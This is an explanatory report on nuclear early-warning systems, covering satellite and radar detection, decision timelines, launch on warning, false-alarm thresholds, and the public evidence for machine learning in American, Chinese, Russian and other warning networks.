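# AI in Nuclear Early Warning: Combining Satellite, Radar and Cyber Intelligence

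## What a nuclear warning system has to do

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers, communication links and people that detects a missile attack and reports it to national leaders in time for them to act. It is the front end of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders control nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, and China has more recently built its own infrared satellites and large radars. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, point out that automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades. The newer interest is in machine learning, and in using it to merge satellite and radar data with imagery, intercepted signals and cyber intelligence.

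Much of the subject is classified. The public record is most extensive for the United States, where it includes declassified histories, accounts by former officers, and a redacted 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) examines that instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, written for the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, and cautions that newer procedures and equipment may have replaced parts of it.

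### Warning and assessment

Pre-launch warning is notice, hours to weeks ahead, that an adversary may be preparing an attack. Launch warning is notice that missiles are already in flight. Specialists traditionally call these strategic and tactical warning, but usage varies. Strategic Command's instruction classifies notice received only minutes before hostilities as strategic warning. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) also uses "strategic warning" for the detection of missiles in flight.

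Pre-launch warning is easier to check against experience than launch warning. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, observed that analysts who give pre-launch warning can practise on crises well short of nuclear war. Over the years, leaders can compare the analysts' forecasts with events and learn how far to believe them. Launch warning has no such track record, so engineers must infer how the system would perform in a real attack from limited tests and other countries' missile launches.

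A report of a launch also leaves most of a leader's questions unanswered. A space launch, a missile test and the first shot of a war can all begin with a similar bright plume. Attack assessment means judging whether a detected launch is an attack, how many missiles are involved, where they came from and what they are aimed at. Turner thought that a system that could report an attack but not identify its target was useful for alerting and corroboration, but did not solve the warning problem. Strategic Command's instruction divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from a background that includes aurora and solar glare), discrimination (using features such as location and heading to judge whether the event is a threat) and notification of the command centres.

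### What each source contributes

Infrared satellites can detect the heat of rocket exhaust within a minute or so of launch, deep inside another country's territory, but only while the engine burns. A solid-fuelled intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns for only about 170 seconds, according to a 2026 talk at the American Physical Society, *The "Golden Dome"*. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for about 289 seconds, by the figures in a technical supplement from the American Physical Society (2025). Computers estimate the missile's launch point and heading from the plume. When two satellites view the same plume from different angles, they can also fix its position in three dimensions.

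Ground radars send out radio pulses and measure the echoes from objects in flight, whether or not an engine is burning. A computer uses these measurements to track each object and predict where it will land. A radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon, so the radar's report comes minutes after the satellite's. Aircraft carrying radars can fill gaps in coverage. Separate sensors in orbit detect nuclear explosions, which can confirm that an attack is real, but only after a weapon has gone off.

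Imagery, signals and cyber intelligence provide evidence about preparations and intent. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) imagines a crisis in which Russia disperses its mobile ICBMs and moves nuclear-capable aircraft forward while intruders probe NATO's command networks. These actions would all be alarming, but a government that feared attack might take most of them to protect its forces.

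The US guards against mistaken launch reports through dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor relying on different physics must both report an attack before officers treat it as confirmed. In practice, these are infrared satellites and radar. Solar glare, for example, can confuse an infrared detector, but it does not produce a radar echo that matches a missile's path. The safeguard fails when a single fault or deception misleads both sensors (a shared-cause error).

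Warning systems may also leave gaps in coverage. Strategic Command's instruction grades infrared and radar coverage by colour, and green, the top grade, requires a system to cover only 75 percent of the threat area.

### One missile flight, minute by minute

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, reconstructed the American response to a Russian ICBM attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), counting time from the moment of launch.

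- **Minute 1.** An infrared satellite detects the plume and sends the data to warning teams at several command centres. These include Strategic Command and the US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD).
- **Minute 4.** The warning teams must state their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America: none, medium or high.
- **Minutes 4 to 9.** If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach to a conference.
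- **Minutes 9 to 10.** The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options for striking back and their consequences, and recommends one.
- **Minutes 10 to 15.** Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight. Warning teams confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted targets.
- **Minutes 10 to 17.** The president deliberates.
- **Minute 17.** The president gives the decision and proves their identity with a code.
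- **Minutes 18 to 22.** The Pentagon's war room sends the order, and missile crews check that it is authentic.
- **Minutes 22 to 27.** US ICBMs leave their silos.
- **Minutes 27 to 30.** The first Russian warheads explode.

In this sequence, the president hears the options for nuclear retaliation before any radar data arrives. If the radars confirm the attack at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to decide. The later steps can't be shortened much, because crews need time to check the order and fire before the warheads arrive, so every delay in detection or assessment reduces the president's time to think.

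That seems to conflict with one common description of the safeguard. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's account, satellite data alone can start the conference, and Hays also suggests that infrared indications might be enough to wake the president. Most likely, dual phenomenology determines when officers call an attack confirmed, and they start telephoning before then.

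Other estimates of the president's decision time differ. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two to three minutes at best. A Nuclear Threat Initiative issue brief quotes a maximum of twelve minutes. Blair's timeline allows about seven, counting from the end of the first briefing. These are reconstructions of a procedure that nobody has completed in earnest, so they are best read as a range.

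### Missiles from submarines

A submarine can fire from much closer. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes and of a submarine-launched one at "only minutes". If the flight took 12 minutes, on Blair's schedule the warhead would land two minutes after the president's first briefing ended and five minutes before the decision. Radars facing the sea would pick up a missile from nearby waters sooner than one from Siberia, and officers would hurry or skip steps, but a second sensor would have much less time to correct the first. Turner also noted that a missile rising from the open ocean does not show whose it is.

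The flight could be shorter still on a depressed trajectory, a lower and flatter path than the usual arc. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, found that such flights would take about as long as ICBM crews need to launch or bombers need to escape. It is less clear how likely anyone was to try this. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet commanders who wanted shorter flights would more probably move a few submarines closer and fire on ordinary paths, although this would save less time. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

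### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. The argument for it is that an attacker knows where missile silos are, and a missile still in its silo when a warhead arrives may never be launched. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified records, suggests that firing on warning was the best military answer to a Soviet submarine strike on US missile sites. Early warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and the satellites of the early 1970s made launch on warning more practical, according to another National Security Archive collection.

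How far any state relies on launch on warning today is uncertain. Hays writes that Washington is deliberately ambiguous about whether it would launch on warning, launch after the first explosions or ride out the whole attack. (Hays calls the second option "launch under attack", a phrase Lewis uses for launch on warning.) The Pentagon assesses that China's satellites and radars are meant to enable an "early warning counterstrike", its term for the Chinese version of launch on warning. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find few signs in Chinese writings that this posture includes a strict dual phenomenology rule, though they say that high confidence is not possible.

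The policy makes a false alarm more dangerous. A government that intends to ride out an attack can wait to see whether the predicted impact happens, but one that intends to launch before impact has to decide without that check. It also cannot reverse the decision. Lewis notes that no one can countermand the order afterwards, and Hays notes that no one can disable an ICBM after launch. A mistaken warning could therefore start the war that the system exists to deter. Officials saw the problem early. In one critique, Carter administration officials accepted that a president could decide on retaliation in a few minutes but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

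### Two errors, one threshold

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or fail to report a real one. Launch on warning requires both false alarms and missed attacks to be extremely rare. Turner remarked that these two requirements "work against each other" and used a simplified example to show why.

A detector passes each apparent launch to a counter, which holds the number from the last five minutes. When the count reaches a threshold $N$, the system sends a warning. Suppose an enemy launches 20 missiles within five minutes and the detector catches each one with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. The chance of a warning is the chance of catching at least $N$ of them:

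$$P = \sum_{n=N}^{20} \binom{20}{n}\,0.7^{\,n}\,0.3^{\,20-n}$$

Now suppose there is no attack, but noise sets off the detector at random, $r$ times an hour on average. A false warning occurs when one of these false detections arrives and exactly $N-1$ others came in the preceding period $T$, here five minutes. That happens at the rate

$$R = r \cdot \frac{(rT)^{N-1}}{(N-1)!}\,e^{-rT}$$

At a threshold of 11, with 20.6 false detections an hour, Turner's system warns of the attack about 95 percent of the time and gives two false warnings a year. The other rows of the table were calculated with the same formulas at different thresholds.

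| Threshold | Chance of warning of a 20-missile attack | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.9% | about 280 a year |
| 11 | 95% | 2 a year |
| 13 | 77% | 1 in about 23 years |
| 15 | 42% | 1 in about 1,400 years |

The numbers are hypothetical, but real systems have the same trade-off. With the sensors unchanged, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The result is also sensitive to the noise rate. If noise rises from 20.6 to 21.5 false detections an hour, false warnings rise from two a year to three, and at 50 false detections an hour there are about 3,000 false warnings a year.

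Better sensors can reduce both errors at once. A detector that caught 99 percent of launches would allow a threshold of 19 and almost no false warnings. But Turner pointed out that an enemy could then launch 18 missiles without triggering a warning.

Where to set the threshold depends on how the warning will be used. Turner thought two false warnings a year acceptable for a message that only put forces on alert and that other sensors would then check, but wanted a far stricter standard for anything that could trigger a launch. In its instruction, Strategic Command similarly accepts more false reports in exchange for speed when short-range missiles are aimed at troops in a region, since the usual response is to take cover or fire interceptors. For attacks on North America, it requires "unambiguous" warning. Yet according to the same instruction, the rate of anomalous reports is adjustable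 and no setting can eliminate them. Hayes finds the requirement for unambiguous information hard to reconcile with how degraded real information usually is.

### Automation before machine learning

Turner's counter is an example of the older kind of automation, in which people write the rules. In warning centres, according to Saltini and colleagues, software raises an alert if a heat signature or a flight path crosses a preset limit, then calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time to impact. Mishra and Reiner call such systems deterministic, because the same input always produces the same output. Nuclear planners have favoured them because engineers can trace and check how they reach a result.

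Operators then validate what the software reports. In the regional warning network that Strategic Command's instruction covers, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to release a missile report. In a crisis the site commander may cut that to one, which speeds up reporting but gives less protection against accidental release. The instruction defines a "false report" as a report of an event that did not happen, and a "mission failure" as a real missile event that an operator does not release. If the data lines or central computers fail, crews pass their reports by voice in a set format.

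In machine learning, software derives rules from data instead of relying on rules written by hand. Most commonly, engineers supply many labelled examples, such as sensor recordings marked "launch" or "not a launch", and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Deep learning does this with neural networks of many layers. These networks can detect patterns that nobody thought to write down, but they are harder to inspect than a list of rules. The output is typically a score, and someone still has to decide how high it must be before the system raises an alert.

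## What the United States, China, Russia and others have built or ordered

Governments publish more about the sensors they buy than about the software that interprets the data. Satellites and radars are expensive and hard to hide, so they appear in budgets, launch records and photographs. Evidence of machine learning comes mostly from contract notices, requests to industry and developers' accounts of their own work. No nuclear-armed state has publicly confirmed that it uses machine learning to judge whether a detected launch is an attack.

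"Fielded" here means that crews use a system for its mission. A system "in test" exists, but its builders are still trying it out. "On order" means that a government has signed a contract, and "proposed" means that it has only announced a plan or asked for bids. "Inferred" means that outsiders have deduced a system's purpose or performance from indirect evidence.

### American satellites and radars

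The main US infrared satellites, all deployed, belong to the Space-Based Infrared System. Six of them, launched between 2011 and 2022, are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where each keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays over one region. They have a poor view of the far north, so the system also has sensors on other satellites, whose elongated orbits keep them high above the northern hemisphere most of the time. Each geosynchronous satellite has one sensor that sweeps a wide area and another that controllers can keep pointed at a smaller area, which helps detect dim or short-burning missiles.

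The large US warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain are also in service. A newer radar in Alaska, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, can measure objects in enough detail to help distinguish warheads from decoys. The US Missile Defense Agency reported that the radar tracked a live ICBM-class target in a June 2025 test.

The Space Force is replacing the satellites in three different orbits:

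- In high orbits, the successor is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR). Lockheed Martin has the contract for two geosynchronous satellites and Northrop Grumman for two that will cover the polar region. Planners originally wanted the first launch in 2025, and by that year they had moved it to 2026.
- In medium orbits, a separate set of missile-tracking satellites is on order. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, has completed the critical design review for the first two orbital planes of the second batch. At that review, engineers settle the detailed design before building.
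- In low orbits, the Space Development Agency launched eight demonstration tracking satellites in 2023 and 2024. It has since signed contracts for more than a hundred others.

The lower orbits are partly meant to help track weapons that are hard to follow with infrared satellites, such as gliders that manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere after their booster burns out. The heat reaching a sensor falls with the square of the distance, so a satellite 1,000 kilometres directly above a target receives about 1,300 times as much as one at 36,000 kilometres with a telescope of the same size.

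Because the new satellites orbit closer to Earth, each one covers less ground and does not stay over it. At 1,000 kilometres, a satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second and travels some 13,000 kilometres during a 30-minute missile flight. No single satellite can follow the whole flight, so software has to match the object one satellite loses with the object another picks up. The new satellites can't work without this matching, which is sensor fusion whether or not the software uses machine learning.

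### The ground system

Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is replacing the software that controls the infrared satellites and processes their data. According to Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates Missile Warning capabilities*, BAE Systems will receive $151 million for the second phase of FORGE's command-and-control software, which crews use to operate the satellites. The contract calls for a prototype that is ready for Next-Gen OPIR and also supports the existing satellites.

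The published evidence, including that award, does not establish that FORGE uses AI, although it sometimes appears in lists of military AI projects. FORGE command and control is a prototype on order. Space Systems Command describes commercial and open-source software, quick purchasing and an open architecture that the government owns, which would make it easier to add machine learning later.

### Pathfinder, Golden Dome and Strategic Command

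The best-known American use of machine learning on warning data is Pathfinder, which NORAD developed with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. Before Pathfinder, air-defence centres received data from many civilian and military radars through separate systems, and much of it never reached an analyst. Pathfinder merges these feeds and uses machine learning to pick out tracks that an operator might otherwise miss. General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD, presented it to Congress in 2021 as a model for combining data from separate systems.

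Press accounts say that Pathfinder fuses more than 300 sensors. That figure measures how many feeds the software can accept, not how often it is right. If most are radars, the total also overstates the independent evidence, because clutter or jamming that confuses one radar may confuse its neighbours. NORAD built Pathfinder mainly to find aircraft and cruise missiles approaching North America, and these fly lower and slower than an ICBM. Pathfinder is therefore evidence that the US military has used machine learning to fuse warning data, but not that it has done so for nuclear missile warning. It is unclear how far NORAD's crews rely on it in 2026. NORAD tried related tools, with more kinds of intelligence, in its Global Information Dominance Experiments.

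Golden Dome, the national missile defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025, is a more likely way for AI to enter missile warning. Officers need only a rough launch point and heading to report an attack, but an interceptor needs a continuous, precise track of each warhead. The same satellites and radars will provide much of the data for both warning and defence.

Golden Dome's design was slow to settle. *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage*, a South China Morning Post report reprinted by The Star, quotes the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, as saying in July 2025 that anyone who claimed to know the final architecture did not, "including me". The report also cites an executive at the defence company Arcfield, who told the trade publication SpaceNews that the necessary data already existed but was in the wrong places. By 2026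 the command-and-control system was taking form, and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in it. This is a statement of intent and does not establish which decisions AI would speed up, or whether Golden Dome's assessments would go to the officers who brief the president on a nuclear attack.

In its 2025 statement to Congress, US Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, said it would use AI to speed up human decisions and keep AI subordinate to human authority. It did not identify a warning system that already uses AI this way.

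### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

The most detailed public description of an AI system for merging missile data with intelligence is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* request for bids from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which closed on September 24, 2026. DIU sought software that could turn scattered data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It said existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that are close together, follow emerging threats and keep models of foreign weapons current.

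The project's inputs are live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. The intelligence reports set it apart from ordinary missile tracking, because a report may be a paragraph of text about what a source thinks a missile brigade is preparing to do, while a radar measurement has a time, a position and a known margin of error. DIU wants software that correlates both and attributes events to particular actors, weapons or patterns of behaviour. It suggests techniques including computer vision, predictive analytics and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a web of linked people, places and objects.

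The call requires data to appear on a screen or be available to a query within 5 seconds of arriving, with a goal of 2 seconds. This limit excludes the time a sensor needs to detect something and send the data, and the time a person needs to understand the result. Five seconds is under 3 percent of the roughly three minutes that warning teams have in Blair's timeline. A faster computer would therefore save the teams little time unless the software also reduced the thinking they have to do, for instance by making comparisons they now make by hand.

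The expected data volume is also a clue to what the software would handle. DIU expects about 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes a minute. The normal rate is 3 to 4 megabits a second, roughly one high-definition video stream. Raw data from a network of satellites and radars would need far more, so the engine would probably receive tracks, selected images and reports that other computers had already processed. If so, it would inherit their mistakes and might lack the original measurements needed to find them. A crisis or a large attack would produce a burst, at about 200 times the normal rate. Bidders must show that their software can handle the burst, but stable performance under 2 seconds at that peak only counts in their favour and is not required.

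Operators would see the results on visual displays, and other machines would receive them over a fast data connection to "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". The alerts must work whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the process runs automatically. DIU does not say which tasks belong under which arrangement, so the wording covers both automatically turning a telescope towards a new object and the much larger step of automatically raising a command centre's alert level.

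Several requirements would help someone judge the system. Each output must include its reasoning, a confidence score and its provenance (a record of which source each part came from). With good provenance, an officer could discover that three apparently separate alerts all came from one satellite. Bidders must also give the government enough documentation to evaluate the algorithms, the models, and the training and test data.

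These requirements are in tension with another of the call's aims, which is to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". If no analyst could have found a pattern, an analyst with only a few minutes may not be able to check it, even if the software lists its sources clearly. Developers might still be able to test such patterns in advance against past events, and DIU gives credit to bidders who can validate their models on representative operational cases.

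DIU gives numbers for delay and data volume but none for false alarms or missed attacks, which is the biggest omission. It asks for "high-confidence notifications" and favours bidders whose benchmarks show significant improvements over existing systems, but it does not say how large the improvement must be or which test should measure it. It also does not require confidence scores to be accurate, so that about nine in ten events scored at 90 percent turn out to be real. The missing numbers may be in the additional detail given to companies that reach the second stage of bidding.

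The project's call specifies open standards, which are published formats that let different companies' products work together. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) instead describes the planned system as open-source, which would mean that its makers publish the code. Outsiders would probably not be able to inspect the code.

The engine is a proposal, and DIU does not appear to have announced an award by early December 2026. Bidders first demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment, which will show little about how it performs on real intelligence. They need top-secret clearances to take the contract. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition, and more than one Pentagon organisation could then use it.

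DIU also does not name nuclear warning as the mission. "Space and missile threats" could mean satellites that approach American ones, or short-range missiles fired at troops. Peck places the project in conventional missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors, and mentions similar work by Northrop Grumman with the AI company Camgian and by BAE with Scale AI. It is reasonable to infer a role in nuclear warning from the engine's inputs, since the infrared satellites and radars that track missiles for missile defence also warn of nuclear attack, but no published document confirms that role.

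### China's satellites and radars

In its December 2025 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Department of Defense assessed that China had probably made progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", or launch on warning, during 2024 and would keep refining it for the rest of the decade.

According to the report, China launched two more Huoyan-1 satellites into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. Officially, they belong to a series of communications test satellites. The Pentagon thinks they probably carry infrared sensors, so their warning role is inferred with some confidence. They can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre within three to four minutes.

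The Department of Defense qualifies the figure with "reportedly" and does not say who measured it or how. If the figure is right, China's satellites are nearly as fast as the American ones in Blair's timeline. But Blair's four minutes include the time people take to judge the alert and state their confidence in it, while the Chinese figure covers only the time until an alert reaches a command centre.

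The figures also leave little time for a second infrared observation. A solid-fuelled ICBM that burns for 170 seconds would keep burning for at least 80 seconds after detection. If the three to four minutes are counted from launch, its engine would burn out before the alert arrived. Anyone in the command centre who doubted the alert could study the recorded data but would get no new information about the missile until radar detected it.

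China has several large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away. The US Department of Defense judges that they can probably corroborate satellite alerts and add data, which would give commanders enough information to order a counterstrike in time. Richter and Tom could not determine whether Chinese procedure requires that corroboration.

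China has expanded the missile force that would act on a warning along with the warning system itself. The Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles. In December 2024, Chinese crews launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon reads the launches as evidence that China can fire many silo-based missiles quickly, which an early warning counterstrike would require.

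Matt Korda explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026) that the Pentagon changed the report's format to concentrate on new information instead of repeating earlier assessments. A satellite or radar missing from the 2025 edition has therefore not necessarily gone out of service. CSIS, a Washington research institute, includes early warning aircraft, electronic intelligence satellites and unmanned systems in China's wider network, and describes improving warning as a continuing challenge for China's military.

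### The "big data platform"

In 2025, Chinese engineers described a "distributed early warning detection big data platform", software to join these sensors. Li Xudong led the team at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, a major developer of Chinese military radar, and published the work in the Chinese journal *Modern Radar*. Outside China, the paper is known mainly through press reports, which disagree even on its date. The Star gives September 2, and Asia Times gives July.

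The Star attributes to the developers the headline claim that the platform can follow 1,000 missiles fired at China from anywhere in the world. However, the sentence it quotes from the paper describes computing capacity, stating that the prototype can schedule "up to 1,000 data processing tasks across nodes". A task could be anything from updating one missile's track to converting a file. A single missile might need several tasks, or one task might handle many missiles. The developers may have made the stronger claim elsewhere in the paper, but the quoted sentence does not support it. A second Asia Times article states the figure more definitely, as "up to 1,000 real-time missile launches worldwide".

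Even if the figure of 1,000 missiles is correct, it is of little use for judging the system, because it doesn't measure how accurate the tracks were, how often the software confused two objects, or how it performed when a sensor failed. Nobody outside the project has published a test of any of these.

According to the quoted passages, the platform collects finished products from the top level of existing warning systems: target tracks, detection images, launch alerts, warnings of incoming threats and identification results. It converts them from many formats into one and makes them available to headquarters. The engineers describe the design as "physically dispersed, logically unified", meaning the data stay on computers in different places but users can search them as if they were in one place. Older sensors can join the platform without an overhaul.

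The platform moves data using QUIC, a protocol that many websites also use. Older internet connections deliver all data in strict order, so one lost packet can delay everything behind it. QUIC carries several streams in parallel, so a loss in one need not delay the others. This helps on a military network with little bandwidth and a lot of interference. QUIC makes data delivery more reliable, but it does not affect whether a launch alert is correct.

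So the prototype looks mostly like a data-management system. According to The Star, the researchers say the collected data will later help to train AI. Such data is valuable because real launches are rare and records of them usually sit in separate archives. But there is no published evidence that machine learning already classifies launches on the platform. The platform can also reportedly tell warheads from decoys, but if it works on identification results from other systems, that ability belongs largely to the sensors and their software.

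The system is best described as a prototype in testing with the Chinese military. The paper, as quoted, says that the team has tested it at several nodes of the warning network. The Star reports that the military has deployed it, but also that it is at an early stage and that the researchers consider it imperfect.

It's hard to see why the same article calls the platform the first missile defence system known to achieve planet-wide coverage. The platform adds no sensors, so it covers only what China's existing ones do, and US infrared satellites have detected launches across most of the world since the 1970s. It also has no interceptors, a point that a Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times made by calling it a brain and nervous system, whereas Golden Dome would have fists as well.

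That makes the platform more relevant to nuclear warning than the comparison with Golden Dome suggests. A network that tracks missiles but cannot shoot them down is mainly useful for deciding what to do before they land. In a 2024 report cited by Asia Times, Jacob Mezey of the Atlantic Council argues that the sensor networks China is building for missile defence also support a possible launch-on-warning posture. It is unknown whether this software sends alerts to the people who would order a nuclear launch.

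### Russia

Russia operates a large warning network with very little documented AI in it. Its infrared satellites, called Tundra, travel in elongated orbits that keep them above the northern hemisphere for long periods. Russia launched six between 2015 and 2022 to replace a Soviet-designed series. The last working satellites in that series failed in 2014, which left the country without early-warning satellites for more than a year.

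It is uncertain how many Tundra satellites still work. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, tracks their orbits using public data. These satellites need regular small corrections to stay on their paths, and some of the older ones appear to have stopped making them. That is good evidence of a fault but not proof. Analysts also cannot tell from orbital data whether a satellite that holds its orbit has a working sensor.

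Russia depends more on its radars. It has built a ring of Voronezh radars, which are prefabricated and so take less time to put up than Soviet models. They range from Kaliningrad in the west to Irkutsk in Siberia, and some older radars remain in service. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck the Voronezh site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage. Russia has not reported on repairs.

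If few satellites are working, the radars would often provide both the first report of an attack and its confirmation. Russian officers would then lose several minutes of warning and much of the benefit of dual phenomenology.

Russian officials often speak about military AI, but there is no reliable public account of machine learning in the country's early-warning satellites or radars. Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, is a poor example of AI in early warning, though it is often cited as one. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman describes a system of sensors and preset conditions with a human crew in a bunker, which is older, rule-based automation. Perimeter was also built to carry out retaliation, whereas a warning system has to recognise an attack.

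President Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. Neither government has said what the help consisted of, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two networks share any designs or software. If they do, they might also share some weaknesses.

### Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

Britain contributes the radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which is part of the American network and also warns the British government. In 2009, France launched two small infrared demonstration satellites to collect images of the Earth's background, which a warning system needs to pick out a missile's plume. It did not follow them with an operational system. In October 2025, France and Germany signed a letter of intent for JEWEL, a joint warning project with satellites and ground radars. A related EU-funded project, Odin's Eye, is studying the satellites. Both projects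 are still being planned and designed, and European governments still rely on American infrared data.

Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons but face North Korean missiles that could carry them and arrive within a few minutes. Both have fielded long-range radars and radar-equipped warships, and both receive launch warnings from the United States. Since December 2023, the three countries have shared missile warning data in real time. Japan lost an infrared sensor it planned to test on the ALOS-3 satellite when the launch rocket failed in March 2023. South Korea has put five reconnaissance satellites into orbit since December 2023. Their optical or radar images can help find missiles before launch, but the satellites pass over North Korea only at intervals, so they cannot provide continuous launch warning.

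India has used its long-range Swordfish radar, developed from an Israeli design, in missile defence tests. It has not confirmed having any infrared missile-warning satellites. Even with them, it would have very little warning of an attack from neighbouring Pakistan. None of these countries has published evidence that it uses AI to merge its missile warning data.

The table sets out the main systems, with the evidence for AI in each.

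| Country | System | Status in late 2026 | Public evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Space-Based Infrared System and early warning radars | Fielded | No confirmed role in attack assessment |
| United States | New infrared satellites in high, medium and low orbits | On order; low-orbit demonstrators launched | None specific, but low orbits require automated fusion |
| United States | FORGE command and control | Prototype on order | None in the award that Space Systems Command announced |
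| United States | Pathfinder | Used by NORAD; present extent unclear | Machine learning on data from a reported 300 or more sensors, mainly for air defence |
| United States | Golden Dome command and control | In development | Leaders intend a key role |
| United States | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Proposed; no known award | Required by DIU; nuclear role inferred |
| China | Huoyan-1 satellites and large phased-array radars | In service; satellites' warning role inferred | None documented |
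| China | Early warning "big data platform" | Prototype in test with the military | Developers plan to use its data to train AI |
| Russia | Tundra satellites | Fielded; number working uncertain | None documented |
| Russia | Voronezh and older radars | Fielded; one site damaged in 2024 | None documented |
| Britain | Fylingdales radar | Fielded, within the US network | None documented |
| France and Germany | JEWEL | Proposed | None documented |
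| Japan and South Korea | National radars with US satellite warnings | Fielded | None documented |
| India | Swordfish radar | Used in missile defence tests | None documented |

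## Recognising a missile launch in satellite and radar data

Before anyone can compare a satellite report with a radar report, computers have to process each sensor's raw measurements, mostly by discarding data, to give an officer a track, a probable missile type and a predicted point of impact to judge.

### From infrared image to missile type

An infrared satellite records sunlit cloud, warm ground and sea along with any missile. From 36,000 kilometres, a plume covers a few pixels at most and has no visible shape. The software therefore estimates what the scene would look like without a missile and subtracts it. One simple method replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which erases small bright points and leaves a smooth background. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020), a survey from China's Air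 Force Early Warning Academy, found that such filters suit uniform scenes like sea or desert but fail to remove all of the background when it is mixed.

Another group of methods treats the image $D$ as the sum of a background $B$ and targets $T$, and searches for the split that minimises

$$\|B\|_* + \lambda\|T\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D = B + T$$

The first term is small when a few repeating patterns describe the whole background, and the second is small when only a few pixels contain targets. Engineers choose the weight $\lambda$; if it is too high, faint missiles end up in the background, and if it is too low, bright cloud edges count as targets. A neural network can instead learn from examples what backgrounds look like, as in *It's Not the Target, It's the Background* (2025).

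Next, the software flags any remaining pixel above a brightness threshold. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates the probability of detection for a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, with the threshold set so that noise crosses it once in a million chances. An ICBM plume would be about 780,000 times stronger than the sensor's noise, so detection would be practically certain. The calculation leaves out cloud cover and sunlit backgrounds, which cause most of the difficulty in practice.

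Even if each pixel has only a one-in-a-million chance of a false detection per frame, a sensor with a million pixels would produce about one false detection in every frame. Suppose the software only accepts a detection if two more follow in the next two frames, each in the same pixel or one of the eight around it. At one frame a second, random noise would then create a false track about once in 400 years. But the test only removes noise that changes from frame to frame. A forest fire or a glint of sunlight on cloud can last for minutes and pass it.

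Li and colleagues describe two ways to link frames. Detect-before-track software applies the threshold to each frame and then joins up the surviving points. It is simple and common, but it loses targets too dim to cross the threshold in any single frame. Track-before-detect software first follows many possible paths and adds up the evidence along each, which catches fainter targets but needs far more computing. Neural networks can also learn to link frames. The network in *FeedbackSTS-Det* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) passes information forwards and backwards through a short sequence, so it can use later frames to correct mistakes in earlier ones. Waiting for those later frames delays the result.

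Finally, the computer compares the track's brightness over time with records of known missiles. Burn time helps distinguish solid-fuelled from liquid-fuelled missiles, and a dip in brightness can mark one stage burning out and the next igniting. Older software checks the track against templates written by hand, while a learned classifier can use dozens of measurements at once, including brightness, speed and heading.

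### From radar echo to impact point

Radar software also starts with a threshold. It divides the sky into small cells of distance and direction, and reports a detection when the signal in one cell is much stronger than in neighbouring cells. Because the comparison is local, heavy interference does not cause many false detections, but it can hide a faint object. Distant objects are faint because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal.

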